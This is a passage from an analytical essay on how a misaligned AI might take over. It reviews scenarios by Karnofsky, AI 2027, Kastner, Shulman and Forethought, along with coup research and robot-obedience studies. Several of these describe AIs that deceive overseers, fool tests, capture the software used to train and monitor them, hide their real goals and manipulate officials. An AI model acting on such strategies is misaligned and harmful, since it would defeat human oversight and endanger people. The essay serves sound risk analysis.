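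Eventually the AI would have to make new chips, which AI Impacts thinks is the hardest part. But today's chip industry is complicated partly because companies designed it to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply. An AI with decades to spare could use simpler and much slower methods, such as drawing each circuit with a beam of electrons, which is too slow for any company to use in mass production.

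Doubters reply that the first robots would wear out long before they reached this stage. A robot that builds another from old car parts will probably produce a clumsier one, which will build one clumsier still, and the work will also wear out the original. Making chips and solar panels takes extreme precision and materials from long supply chains that would no longer exist.

Put simply, the disagreement is about how many working robots each robot builds, on average, before it breaks down for good. If the average is 0.9, a thousand robots will have about 9,000 successors in total before the population dies out. If it is 1.2, they will grow to about 38,000 after twenty generations. Starting with more robots protects the AI against accidents and lets the robots specialise, but the population will still die out if the average stays below one. Nobody knows what the average would be. It might start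 above one while good spare parts were plentiful, then fall below one as they ran out.

A lot also depends on how much computing power the AI needs. If one chip can run a mind that controls several robots, there are plenty of chips to salvage. If a single robot needs thousands of the best chips to control it in real time, the robots might run out of usable chips before they could make new ones.

In one long online debate about this scenario, a sceptic initially expected the AI's power to fail within weeks, and guessed that machines which had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 years to get robot production going. After learning that the scenario gave the AI solar panels that worked without the grid, the sceptic agreed that it could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. This concession suggests that such an AI would be taking a gamble, and that "suicide" is too strong a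 word. The AI still could not test the whole plan in advance, so an AI that could wait for proper factories would have good reason to do so. The salvage reply therefore works best for an AI that is already desperate.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Some writers expect an AI to avoid factories by using nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and arrange matter atom by atom. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long emphasized this technology in his warnings. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

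If such machines were possible, nearly every objection in this section would no longer apply. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* lists their advantages. An AI could build them quickly and secretly, they would work without people, and they could give it better computers than today's chips. The AI would cross the self-sufficiency threshold in weeks, without building anything that satellites could photograph.

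The same author thinks this is also why many people dismiss the risk from AI. They consider superintelligence and nanotechnology each unlikely, and both together even less likely. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of both would be 1%. They are probably not independent, since a superintelligent AI would be the most likely inventor of nanotechnology, but the chance of both still can't exceed the chance of the less likely one.

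Living cells show that microscopic machinery can copy itself, but not that anyone could design such machinery to order, get it right without a long series of experiments, and have it make computers. Even a very intelligent AI might need a year or more of laboratory work, and during that time it would depend on people as much as any other AI. A case for takeover that relies on nanotechnology will therefore convince only people who already expect such machinery to be built, but if they are right, a case for safety that relies on the AI needing human maintainers fails.

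### An AI that does not need to survive

The dependence argument assumes that the AI wants to go on existing. AI Impacts states this assumption, but isn't sure that advanced AI systems will have the long-term goals that would make them want this. An AI without such goals has no reason to protect the people who keep it running.

It also has less reason to attack them, since an AI that cares only about finishing today's task has little use for power. But AI Impacts notes that some people commit murder and then kill themselves, and it considers an AI that did the same a smaller problem that still deserves attention. An AI might also have a goal it could complete with a single destructive act, after which its own survival wouldn't matter to it. And an AI that badly wanted to survive might kill everyone because it overestimated how long it could last without them.

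RAND's requirement is harder to avoid, even for an AI that didn't mind dying. If a first attack left survivors, the AI would have to keep running long enough to find them. It would need enough machines to outlast the remaining people, but not machines that could reproduce indefinitely. Such an AI could therefore cause extinction with far fewer machines than Cotra's test requires, though it would probably still need some.

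This would not be a takeover in the sense used here, because the AI would not have kept control of anything. The possibility adds to the risk of extinction, but not to the risk that an AI will end up ruling people.

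## The argument that captured institutions would build the machines

If a government obeyed an AI, the AI would also be able to use an industrial economy, staffed by people who build what their employers ask for. Several writers therefore describe a single takeover with two stages, in which the AI first gains the obedience of institutions and then has them build self-sufficient machines.

These writers argue that workers' ability to stop working would not protect anyone, because workers would stop only if they learned in time that they had a reason to. The danger lies in the period after an AI has enough influence to get the machines built but before it can do without the builders. People could still stop the AI during much of that period, so anyone who tells this story in detail has to explain why they don't, and the best-known versions give different explanations.

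### A headquarters with a human owner

In June 2022, Holden Karnofsky published *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* on Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AIs turned against people and all cooperated, leaving aside why they might do so. He assumes that they are no cleverer than humans, so their advantage is their number. Adapting figures from an earlier report by Cotra, he supposes that training the first AI able to do any remote job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves.

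A commenter objected that the developer might have spent its whole budget on training. Karnofsky replied that anyone who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked.

A workforce of that size would still run in a few server farms, which people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers, do research and build robots and weapons without interference. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment, and have them rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. Or the AIs might trick the company that ran them into hosting the headquarters on servers that seemed to be earning money. They might even get a government to protect the site.

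In the version with human allies, the AIs have no public authority and are sheltered by a private institution. The allies know roughly whom they are working for, while everyone else sees a prosperous firm. People could close it down while it was small, if they knew what it was. They gradually lose that chance as the firm acquires enough weapons and supporters to make governments hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Karnofsky expects that by then people would know that the AIs there wanted autonomy and were behaving badly, but might still be unsure how serious the threat was.

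Private property seems to offer less protection from scrutiny than this argument requires. Courts issue search warrants for private buildings every day, and a firm that bought enough chips and electricity for millions of AIs would interest tax inspectors, journalists and competitors. However, those people mostly look for fraud, and they might be satisfied if the firm paid its bills and taxes.

Karnofsky also expects warning signs to help less than one might hope, because rebels can start fighting very quickly when they see an opportunity. A commenter argued that people who saw the signs might start fighting quickly too, since a takeover would be bad for nearly everybody, but admitted that humanity's record of coordinating on global problems is far from perfect.

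Karnofsky calls the details speculative and offers the headquarters only as an example. He argues more generally that so large a population of AIs would find some way to avoid shutdown. This depends heavily on the AIs cooperating. When another commenter asked why AIs built for different purposes would share goals, Karnofsky said he had no clear answer, but thought similar training might well make them more like one another than like people.

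### Governments that build the robots willingly

In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about an imaginary American company called OpenBrain. In one of its two endings, the race ending, staff find strong but circumstantial evidence that the company's best AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The AI then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it rather than to the company.

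In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is advising cabinet members, generals and leading members of Congress by December 2027. It gains influence by giving excellent advice, arranging favours between politicians and perhaps occasionally using blackmail. AI 2027 does not claim that Agent-5 could talk anybody into anything. It even suggests that the story would make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems to underestimate the skill Agent-5 would need, since other lobbyists would be working hard to have it switched off. But officials afraid of losing to China already want to believe Agent-5 is safe, which makes its task easier.

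Agent-5 could attempt an open coup at this point, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it waits. *AI 2027* adds in a note that people still have the advantage in physical power, including nuclear weapons, and that Agent-5 would much rather lose a few years than risk losing permanently.

In the scenario, the robots arrive in 2028. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories for very high pay. Discussing this stage in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expects a superintelligent AI to begin by using the human economy, hiring perhaps millions of people and coaching unskilled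 workers through each step by phone. Such a worker would be a kind of "moist robot". By the end of 2028 in the scenario, the zones are producing a million robots a month, a speed that many people would dispute. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both of them with a single system serving their own aims, and in 2030 that system kills nearly everyone.

In *AI 2027*, elected leaders and generals keep their positions throughout, although by late 2029 their authority is only nominal. The public learns of the danger in October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the staff's warning to the *New York Times*. This causes an outcry, and the government responds by supervising OpenBrain more closely. But the public has no proof, and people who keep predicting disaster lose credibility each month that it doesn't happen. According to the scenario's summary, Agent-5 has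 little trouble getting itself used more widely, because people wanted to use it anyway.

AI 2027 describes December 2027, before the zones exist and about two and a half years before the killing, as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. People could probably still have switched Agent-5 off that month. Both statements can be true if people remain physically able to shut an AI down for a while after they have lost any realistic prospect of deciding to.

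The argument leaves unclear when institutions would lose the ability to remove Agent-5. If a government could change its mind within days of a shock, people would keep a real chance of removing Agent-5 well into 2028, perhaps until drones could defend its data centres. In that case, machines would help remove the last chance of stopping it. If captured officials would never order its removal, that chance would disappear before the first new factory opened.

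### A quiet takeover by a company head

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, is set in the same imagined world and is about a human plotter. Kastner assumes that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check an AI's goals afterwards, and admits that these assumptions are in some tension.

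The head of OpenBrain fears that the government will push him aside. In August 2027, he uses an AI that answers only to him to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him too. A few submissive employees give him the access he needs, believing they are helping to investigate spies. Kastner thinks this already puts him in "an essentially winning position", although he has no new office and commands no troops.

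The company head's formal power then shrinks. The government creates an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but the committee relies on advice from AIs that are loyal to him. These AIs urge the government to merge the rival AI projects into OpenBrain, and it does. The rivals' chief executives suspect him and insist on tests, but the AI can fool the tests, and officials dismiss their complaints as envy. In late 2028, the AI runs robot factories and helps design autonomous weapons, leaving hidden flaws that the Pentagon misses. A politician close to the company head wins the presidency, but the company head holds the real power, much as Japan's shoguns did under the emperor.

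An earlier version of the story had a military coup instead. In the comments, Kastner explained that an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the human military could probably do something less heavy-handed. A note to the story adds that a coup might cause a lot of unnecessary turmoil and resistance, even if a superintelligent AI led it.

This is a good reason to doubt that a robot army would seize power. By the time robots could win such a fight, whoever controlled them would probably have easier ways to get power. But the story doesn't show that the plotter could do without robots altogether, because the Pentagon's weapons still have flaws he could use if someone exposed him. Nobody knows about these flaws, so they don't deter anyone, but a plotter without them to fall back on would have to be more careful and might fail.

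Before August 2027, fairly ordinary security, such as a rule that several people must approve sensitive access, could have stopped him. Kastner thinks a concerned government could prevent this sort of takeover more easily than it could prevent misalignment. After August, somebody would have to discover the AIs' real goals, and the AIs get steadily better at hiding them. Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takes over first.

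The story is relevant to misaligned AI because, as Kastner points out, it would look much the same from the outside if the AI were using the company head and meant to turn on him later. He would be a human proxy who believed the plot was his own. His secrecy would protect the AI, and he would have a strong motive to defeat any inspection that might reveal its real goals.

One commenter doubted that slightly biased news feeds and a little sabotage of opponents could do so much, and guessed that they would multiply the odds of success by ten at most. That would raise the company head's chance from one in a thousand to only about 1%, or from 10% to slightly more than half. The commenter added that a 10% chance without any secretly loyal AI would already be alarming, and later accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were vastly better than any human at politics, as the scenario assumes.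 The plot requires influencing both large groups and particular individuals, but another reader knew of plenty of research on nudging large groups and none on getting particular individuals to do particular things.

### An AI that bargains with states

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for help with the 2022 essay, gave a broader account in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his account, the decisive loss happens early and inside computers, when AIs gain control of the software that people use to train and monitor them. People then get reassuring reports, and whatever they build with the AIs' help makes the AIs stronger.

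If the AIs can wait, they would hardly need to fight, because countries that distrust one another would build robot industries and largely automated armies for fear of falling behind. Eventually the machines would disobey an order. Shulman thinks this could happen even if no country built a robot army, because AIs would also be operating factory robots.

Shulman also describes an AI that has to act early, and so bargains. It could offer advanced technology to a country that was behind in the AI race, in return for workers and for server farms and robots that the AI would control. It could also threaten enough destruction to make other governments hesitate to bomb its computers. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept the offer. Shulman replied that each government would worry about another country accepting it, and that the AI could provide some benefits immediately,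 so a government wouldn't have to take everything on trust.

Human armies would then fight on the AI's side. Shulman expects human factions pursuing their own interests to do much of the subjugating, as Cortés's native allies did in Mexico. An AI that made its allies fight better would need fewer of them. He recalls that when American-led forces invaded Iraq, they inflicted something like 100 casualties for each one they suffered, largely because their weapons hit their targets. An AI might give a small ally a similar advantage fairly quickly, and new factories could then expand the ally's forces until nobody dared attack it.

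The soldiers in such an army don't have to be deceived about their orders, because they are obeying their own government, which has made a deal with the AI. This arrangement is much less fragile than unwitting compliance, since the government's leaders already know about the AI and revealing its role would mainly alarm other countries. But it gives those countries a clear enemy. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted much better-armed opponents. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position in those wars but held back for ethical, legal and political reasons, and that AI surveillance would make an insurgency far harder to hide.

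Shulman agreed that an AI that reveals itself early is vulnerable, and he expected AIs to prefer secrecy if they could keep it. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Patel was surprised that it wasn't higher. Shulman answered in part that plotting AIs would have to keep producing work that people rated highly, including plans for suppressing AI rebellions, and that this would put them in a harder position than any human conspirators in history.

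### Where the robots come in

The table treats Shulman's patient AI and his bargaining AI as separate scenarios, because they need robots at different times.

| Scenario | Deception of soldiers needed? | Robots needed before control is lost? | Robots needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: protected headquarters | No, if police and army see no reason to act | Useful but not essential, since other weapons or a friendly government could protect the site | Probably, to overpower everyone else |
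| *AI 2027*: race ending | Mainly of commanders, about the AI's aims and China's weapons | No, by the authors' own dating | Yes, to replace human workers |
| Kastner: company head | No, though the Pentagon trusts flawed weapons | No | Held in reserve and never used against people |
| Shulman: patient AI | Mainly of leaders, who think the machines will obey them | No, since the AIs capture the software first | Yes, to make resistance useless |
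| Shulman: bargaining AI | No, they knowingly serve a government that made a deal | Few, if allied armies and threats are enough | Yes, to end its dependence on allies |

None of these plots depends on ordinary soldiers acting on forged orders. When people are deceived, they are mostly leaders who have misjudged what an AI wants, and the soldiers below them follow lawful orders from their real superiors. The arrest warrant is therefore a poor model of what these writers fear, and an army that authenticated orders very well would still be vulnerable to most of these scenarios.

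Robots also eventually appear in every story in the table. Kastner's comes closest to permanent rule through human institutions, but even there an AI runs the robot factories. So we can't tell from these stories whether an AI could hold power for decades over people whose work it still needed, because in all of them somebody builds the machines before that question becomes urgent.

### Many steps and many routes

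One objection is that stories with many steps are improbable. In AI 2027, the AI must be misaligned, the committee must vote to continue, the President must refuse a treaty, the generals must accept automation, and so on. If ten steps each had an 80% chance, all ten would happen only about 11% of the time. Adding detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written.

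One reply is that the steps aren't independent, since an AI that had persuaded the committee would be more likely to succeed with the President. The more important reply is that a takeover could happen in many ways, so it is more likely than any one story. Karnofsky expects AIs to mix several methods, and Kastner considers the quiet chief executive only one of a few roughly equally likely stories. Shulman compares imagining such stories to drawing samples. If takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to come up with coherent rough outlines of it, even if an AI would follow none of them. He also calls persuasion, threats and the other methods a "portfolio" of tools, none of which is a magic weapon.

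If ten independent routes each had a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. But the routes aren't independent, because nearly all of them require AIs that are misaligned or secretly loyal to someone, that are extremely capable, and that people fail to catch in time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that these shared conditions hold, and that each route has its 10% chance only if they do. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls to about 20%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 30%. So the reply answers objections to the details of one plot, but not doubts about a condition that all the plots share.

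AI 2027 and Kastner's story both give a single company a commanding lead, which already looks doubtful. Kastner agrees that a takeover by one group would be harder if several were close together. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead. If different companies' AIs ran different parts of the economy and the army, a plot would need their cooperation or a way around them, and any one of them might gain by informing on the others. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs does not help people if the AIs side with one another. That is possible, but it is one more condition that the takeover would depend on.

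Stories like these are still useful for finding out what a takeover would depend on. A writer who has to say what happens each month can't just assert that a clever enough AI would find a way, and *AI 2027* says that this forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky says that much of the reason to tell such stories in advance is that events could move faster than anyone expects. If they did, people would have little time to find the weak points.

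But AI 2027 is a story, and its authors decided how the people in it behave, so it can't measure how real people would. The race ending follows from a committee's 6–4 vote to continue. In the other ending, the same committee looks at the same evidence and votes 6–4 to slow down, and people keep control. The authors thought the race ending more plausible, which is an informed judgement about officials under pressure. They wrote the other ending by asking what would most likely have to happen for people to stay in charge.

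## The argument that human participation is still a check

Some writers think robots matter to a takeover mainly because they would replace people who might refuse to take part. Robots would also keep an AI's power stations and chip plants running, but on this view that matters less. An AI that ruled through human soldiers and officials would depend on them every day, and they could stop obeying long before its chips needed replacing.

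The research organisation Forethought made the fullest case for this view in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Like La Boétie, Forethought argues first that even dictators depend on other people, which spreads power through society. Established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replaced those soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without having to persuade anyone.

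Forethought describes four ways a plotter might get such a force. A head of state could insist that military AI systems follow his orders, with no rule for what they should do when an order is illegal. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty that military testers fail to find. Someone far better at hacking than everyone else could seize the army's existing robots. Or a company with automated factories could build a force before the government could react. None of these cases requires a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

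Once in power, the new ruler could replace everyone else he depended on, including the allies who had helped him. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a similar worry about autonomous weapons. He worries that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

### What carries over to a misaligned AI

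Forethought is mostly concerned with human plotters, but says the danger exists whether or not developers learn to give AI systems the goals they want. If developers failed without realising it, a plotter might stage a coup with AI systems that only seemed loyal to him. He might rule for a while before the systems took power for themselves. He would be less likely to use systems that were obviously misaligned.

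The point about refusal applies to an AI as much as to a general. Robots that obeyed any order from the right channel would obey a misaligned AI that controlled the channel. A secret loyalty would look much like misalignment from the outside, as in Kastner's story. But someone has to build it in, and that person may leave evidence or have accomplices who talk.

An AI would lack some of a human plotter's advantages. A president already commands the armed forces, so he can openly ask for robots that obey him. An AI has no such authority and would have to rely on a human proxy or on a flaw that nobody had noticed.

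Some of the safeguards against human plotters would also work less well against an AI. Forethought suggests training military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would give machines some of the independence that soldiers have now. This might stop a general, but refusals trained into a misaligned system would be less dependable. An off switch that people controlled and that didn't rely on the AI's judgement would be safer. Forethought more tentatively proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving any domestic uprising to human soldiers. That would keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most, but it would help only if they were willing to refuse.

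### Whether robots would add much

The view that human participation is still a check conflicts with the claim that existing forces are enough for a takeover. If soldiers would arrest a parliament because the order looked routine, an AI would gain little by replacing them with robots.

Suppose a plot needs five military units to obey, and each decides independently. If each has a 90% chance of obeying, all five will obey about 59% of the time, so replacing them with robots that always obeyed would add about 41 percentage points to the plot's chances. If deception raised each unit's chance to 99%, all five would obey about 95% of the time, and robots would add only about 5 points. The more easily an AI could deceive soldiers, the less difference robots would make. Anyone who thinks soldiers would almost always obey should therefore be nearly as worried about today's armies as about automated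 ones.

Forethought thinks that people, and not only robots, could carry out a coup. In one of its scenarios, most of the armed forces are still human, but they rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A group of officers hacks the system and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The officers then take the main government buildings without serious opposition. The soldiers know that a coup is under way, and the plotters deceive them only about how many others support it. Research on real coups suggests that deceiving soldiers about this is very useful to plotters.

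### Why officers join coups

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), and interviewed officers who had been involved in several coups in Ghana. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in such a game everyone has a reason to do what others are doing, so each person's choice depends on what they expect the others to choose.

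*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They chose the side they thought would win, to protect both themselves and their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that coups are rarely bloody partly because officers don't want to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact" (Australian Outlook). Generals succeed more often than junior officers, partly because they have more influence over what other officers hear.

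Soldiers' refusal is a less reliable check if officers will support a coup they dislike because they expect it to succeed. An AI would then only have to convince each officer that the others had given in. It would not have to hide the coup or persuade anyone that it was right.

Robots could have a disproportionate effect on the outcome of a coup even if they were a small part of the army. Suppose two of the ten brigades near a capital were automated and under the plotters' control. The commanders of the other eight would know that those two would never desert, so they would be more likely to believe the plotters' claim to have won.

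But what officers expect of each other depends partly on who they think others see as entitled to rule. The historian Danny Orbach criticises Singh for neglecting this. When German officers tried to kill Hitler and overthrow his government in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, however badly he was losing the war. If soldiers learned that an AI was behind a coup, each might expect the others to refuse to take part. An AI would do better to have a popular general lead the coup, but its success would then depend on the general.

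### Why obedience can end within hours

On the afternoon of the 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators told other officers that the entire army had joined them. This influenced many officers while they didn't know whether Hitler had survived. Later that afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. Orbach writes that even some of the conspirators' supporters then began to desert them.

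A unit can change sides this quickly because obeying the first order hardly requires a decision. The order arrives through the usual channel, no other order contradicts it, and an officer who refuses will stand out. Once a rival order arrives, he has to disobey somebody. He also knows his colleagues have probably heard the same news.

Suppose someone will stay with the plotters as long as he expects more than half of his colleagues to stay. At first he expects 80% to stay. When he hears the news, he considers only how his colleagues will react to it, and lowers his estimate to 60%. Then he realises that some of them will leave because they expect others to leave. If this brings his estimate below half, he leaves too, even if he hasn't changed his mind about politics or who ought to rule.

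The same thing happened more slowly in Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and in the first few hours some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Within days the army had turned against the rebels, whose own soldiers were deserting.

In Moscow in 1991, the officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev had more force than their opponents and the support of the top commanders. Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The fear of refusal was enough to stop them, and plotters with robot troops would have had much less reason for that fear.

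The Turkish coup of 2016 failed even though the plotters took over the main broadcasters. They didn't manage to kill President Erdogan, who spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. In Ghana in 1967, plotters caused so much confusion that senior officers hesitated to oppose them, but loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them. The Strategy Bridge takes this as a sign that loyalty sometimes matters more than messaging, contrary to Singh's reading of the case.

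An AI might control communications far better than the Turkish plotters did, and might imitate voices so well that officers would distrust a genuine call from their president. But they would then have reason to distrust the AI's orders too, and many would probably stay in their barracks until they knew more. Their inaction would help a plotter who already had a few reliable units, since he mainly needs the others not to interfere, but it would not help an AI that had no other soldiers to carry out its orders.

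### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. The standard data come from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which they have kept updating. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. By October 2024 they had recorded 491 attempts, of which 245 had succeeded. They added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and said that substantial revisions would follow, so these figures may change.

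The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a rival dataset, gives a similar success rate of 54%, based on 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026. It also lists 281 conspiracies. If these count as failures, the rate falls to 41%, and it would fall further if anyone could count the plots that were never discovered.

These figures show that a small group can quite often get enough of an army to obey, or at least to stand aside, but not that the group could rule for long, because Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. Singh uses almost the same test, as Anderson (2016) notes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*.

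The figures also don't give the odds for an AI. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of being hanged, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of the government's strength. The model is theoretical, but the point seems right. An AI that could wait might not move until its chances were well above half, while one that expected its developer to replace it next month might act at much lower odds. Anderson also cautions that a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one where a coup would be a complete break with the past. The countries that lead in AI have had few recent coups to study.

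### When nobody knows there is anything to refuse

People who think an AI could take over through existing institutions can reply that none of these plotters managed to hide what they were doing. A soldier can refuse to take part in a coup only if he knows there is one. In a case of unwitting compliance, neither he nor anyone who might send him a rival order knows. Fear of being on the losing side also has no effect on a clerk who doesn't know that a takeover is under way.

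This reply is strong when the AI needs only a few isolated acts. If it wants an official to approve a contract or move an inspector to another city, the official probably has no reason to object, and the act may have served its purpose by the time anyone finds out. Evidence from coups is of little use in such cases, because a coup is overt by definition.

The reply is much weaker for lasting rule. A government has to settle disputes, and the people who lose them complain, appeal and look for someone to blame. An AI that wants things people don't want will also eventually have to order something they can recognise as harmful. And it has to keep its secret the whole time. If the risk of exposure were 2% a month (an invented figure), its chance of remaining hidden would be 98% for one month, 78% for a year and only 9% for ten years.

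Exposing the AI would not lead everyone to refuse its orders at once. The officers in Tokyo, Moscow and Ankara could rally to an emperor or an elected president whose authority they recognised. If the AI had been working through the president, its orders would be coming from the person officers would normally turn to. They might still look to a court, a parliament or a senior general, but each officer would have to guess which of these the others would choose. An AI would therefore be safer working through a leader who already held office than through the leader of a coup.

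People's ignorance would also protect an AI very well during the years it takes to replace those who could refuse. Few soldiers would mutiny because the government had bought drones, and soldiers whose battalion has been disbanded are no longer there to refuse later orders.

### Replacing people without a plot

Institutions might replace people in this way even if no AI wanted them to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers has a reason to look after them, and that reason would weaken if AI systems did the work.

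On this account, armed forces restrain a government in two ways. If it treats them or the communities they come from too badly, they might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance would make protest less effective.

All of this could happen without a power grab, or even a misaligned AI in the usual sense. Governments might automate because rival countries were doing so, because AI systems were cheaper than officials, or because such systems wouldn't build their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. Each system might do exactly what its users asked. Since nobody would be deceiving anyone, there would be no secret to expose, and no single order that people could recognise as the one to refuse. Elections might continue but have less and less effect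 on what the government did.

Taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could make the political problem worse. Citizens who once paid for the state would depend on it instead, so the state would gain power over them.

Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens' taxes less. Such states can become less responsive to the public. But this is only a tendency. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy, although it was already one when it found the oil. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but still vote. Perhaps voting would be enough to protect people whose work nobody needed. It is hard to tell, because every democracy so far has also depended on its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues make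 much the same point about why this dependence is easy to overlook.

Gradual disempowerment is not itself a takeover, but it would make one easier, because a misaligned AI would have fewer people to deceive or persuade. Office work may well be automated before soldiering, and Cotra's forecast that fully automated militaries will come late supports this. In that case, the first people replaced would be the analysts, lawyers and staff officers who see enough of a plan to question it. Human soldiers might still carry out the orders, but they would have fewer people to ask whether the orders made sense.

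## Evidence on whether people would act on an AI's orders

Researchers have tested parts of this question by putting robots in charge of people, giving soldiers advice from algorithms, and having AI systems compete with professional persuaders. None of these studies tested how a military unit responds to orders that originated with an AI, so applying them to an army takes some guesswork.

The relevant evidence also depends on whether the soldiers know that an AI is giving the orders. If they don't, their opinion of machines makes no difference.

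### Robots in charge

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared people's obedience to a man and to a robot. The robot was a humanoid 58 centimetres tall, according to Discover's *Apparently we all welcome our new robot overlords* (2014). Each told participants to rename hundreds of computer files from "jpg" to "png". IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that 86% of participants obeyed the man, who wore a lab coat, and 46% obeyed the robot.

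People who obeyed the robot didn't always accept its authority. Some argued with it or tried to avoid the task before giving in. The researchers also warn that people may think a robot is broken if it makes an unusual request, or may treat a nearby person as the one really in charge. A soldier who received a strange order from a machine might react in either way, and would then probably call a human superior.

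Renaming files is very different from arresting a minister. Renaming files harms nobody, and a participant who gets bored can go home. A soldier who refuses an order may face a court martial, which makes refusal harder, but he may also go to prison if he obeys and the plot fails.

Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s involved more serious orders. An experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to another person, who in fact received none. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder version in which a robot instructed one group and a human instructed another. Science in Poland explains that researchers may now repeat the procedure only with ten buttons and a simulated maximum of 150 volts. It reports that two people in each group withdrew.

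So few people refused that the comparison can't show much about whether a robot has less authority than a person. More people might have refused the robot at a higher voltage. A later study at SWPS University, where the same researchers work, found a modest difference, with 63% of participants obeying a robot and 75% obeying a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively under the robot. If soldiers obeyed an AI the same way, they might carry out its orders late or badly, which could be enough to make a coup fail.

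In all these studies, people had volunteered for research at a university. They could reasonably assume that the researchers had approved the robot's requests, so they may have been obeying the university rather than the robot. This weakens the results as evidence that machines have authority of their own. But an AI working inside a ministry would similarly have the ministry's authority behind it.

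If an AI sent orders in a colonel's name, it would get roughly the obedience the colonel gets, so the figures for the human experimenters are a better guide to that case. However, the experimenters gave their instructions in person, and people may be less likely to obey a written message.

If each unit obeyed at the rates Cormier and colleagues found for individuals, all five independent units in the earlier example of a plot would obey 47% of the time when they thought a human was in charge, but only 2% of the time when they knew a machine was.

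### Advice from software

Soldiers mostly encounter AI as a source of advice. They can rely on that advice more than its accuracy justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject it despite evidence that it is reliable, which is called algorithm aversion.

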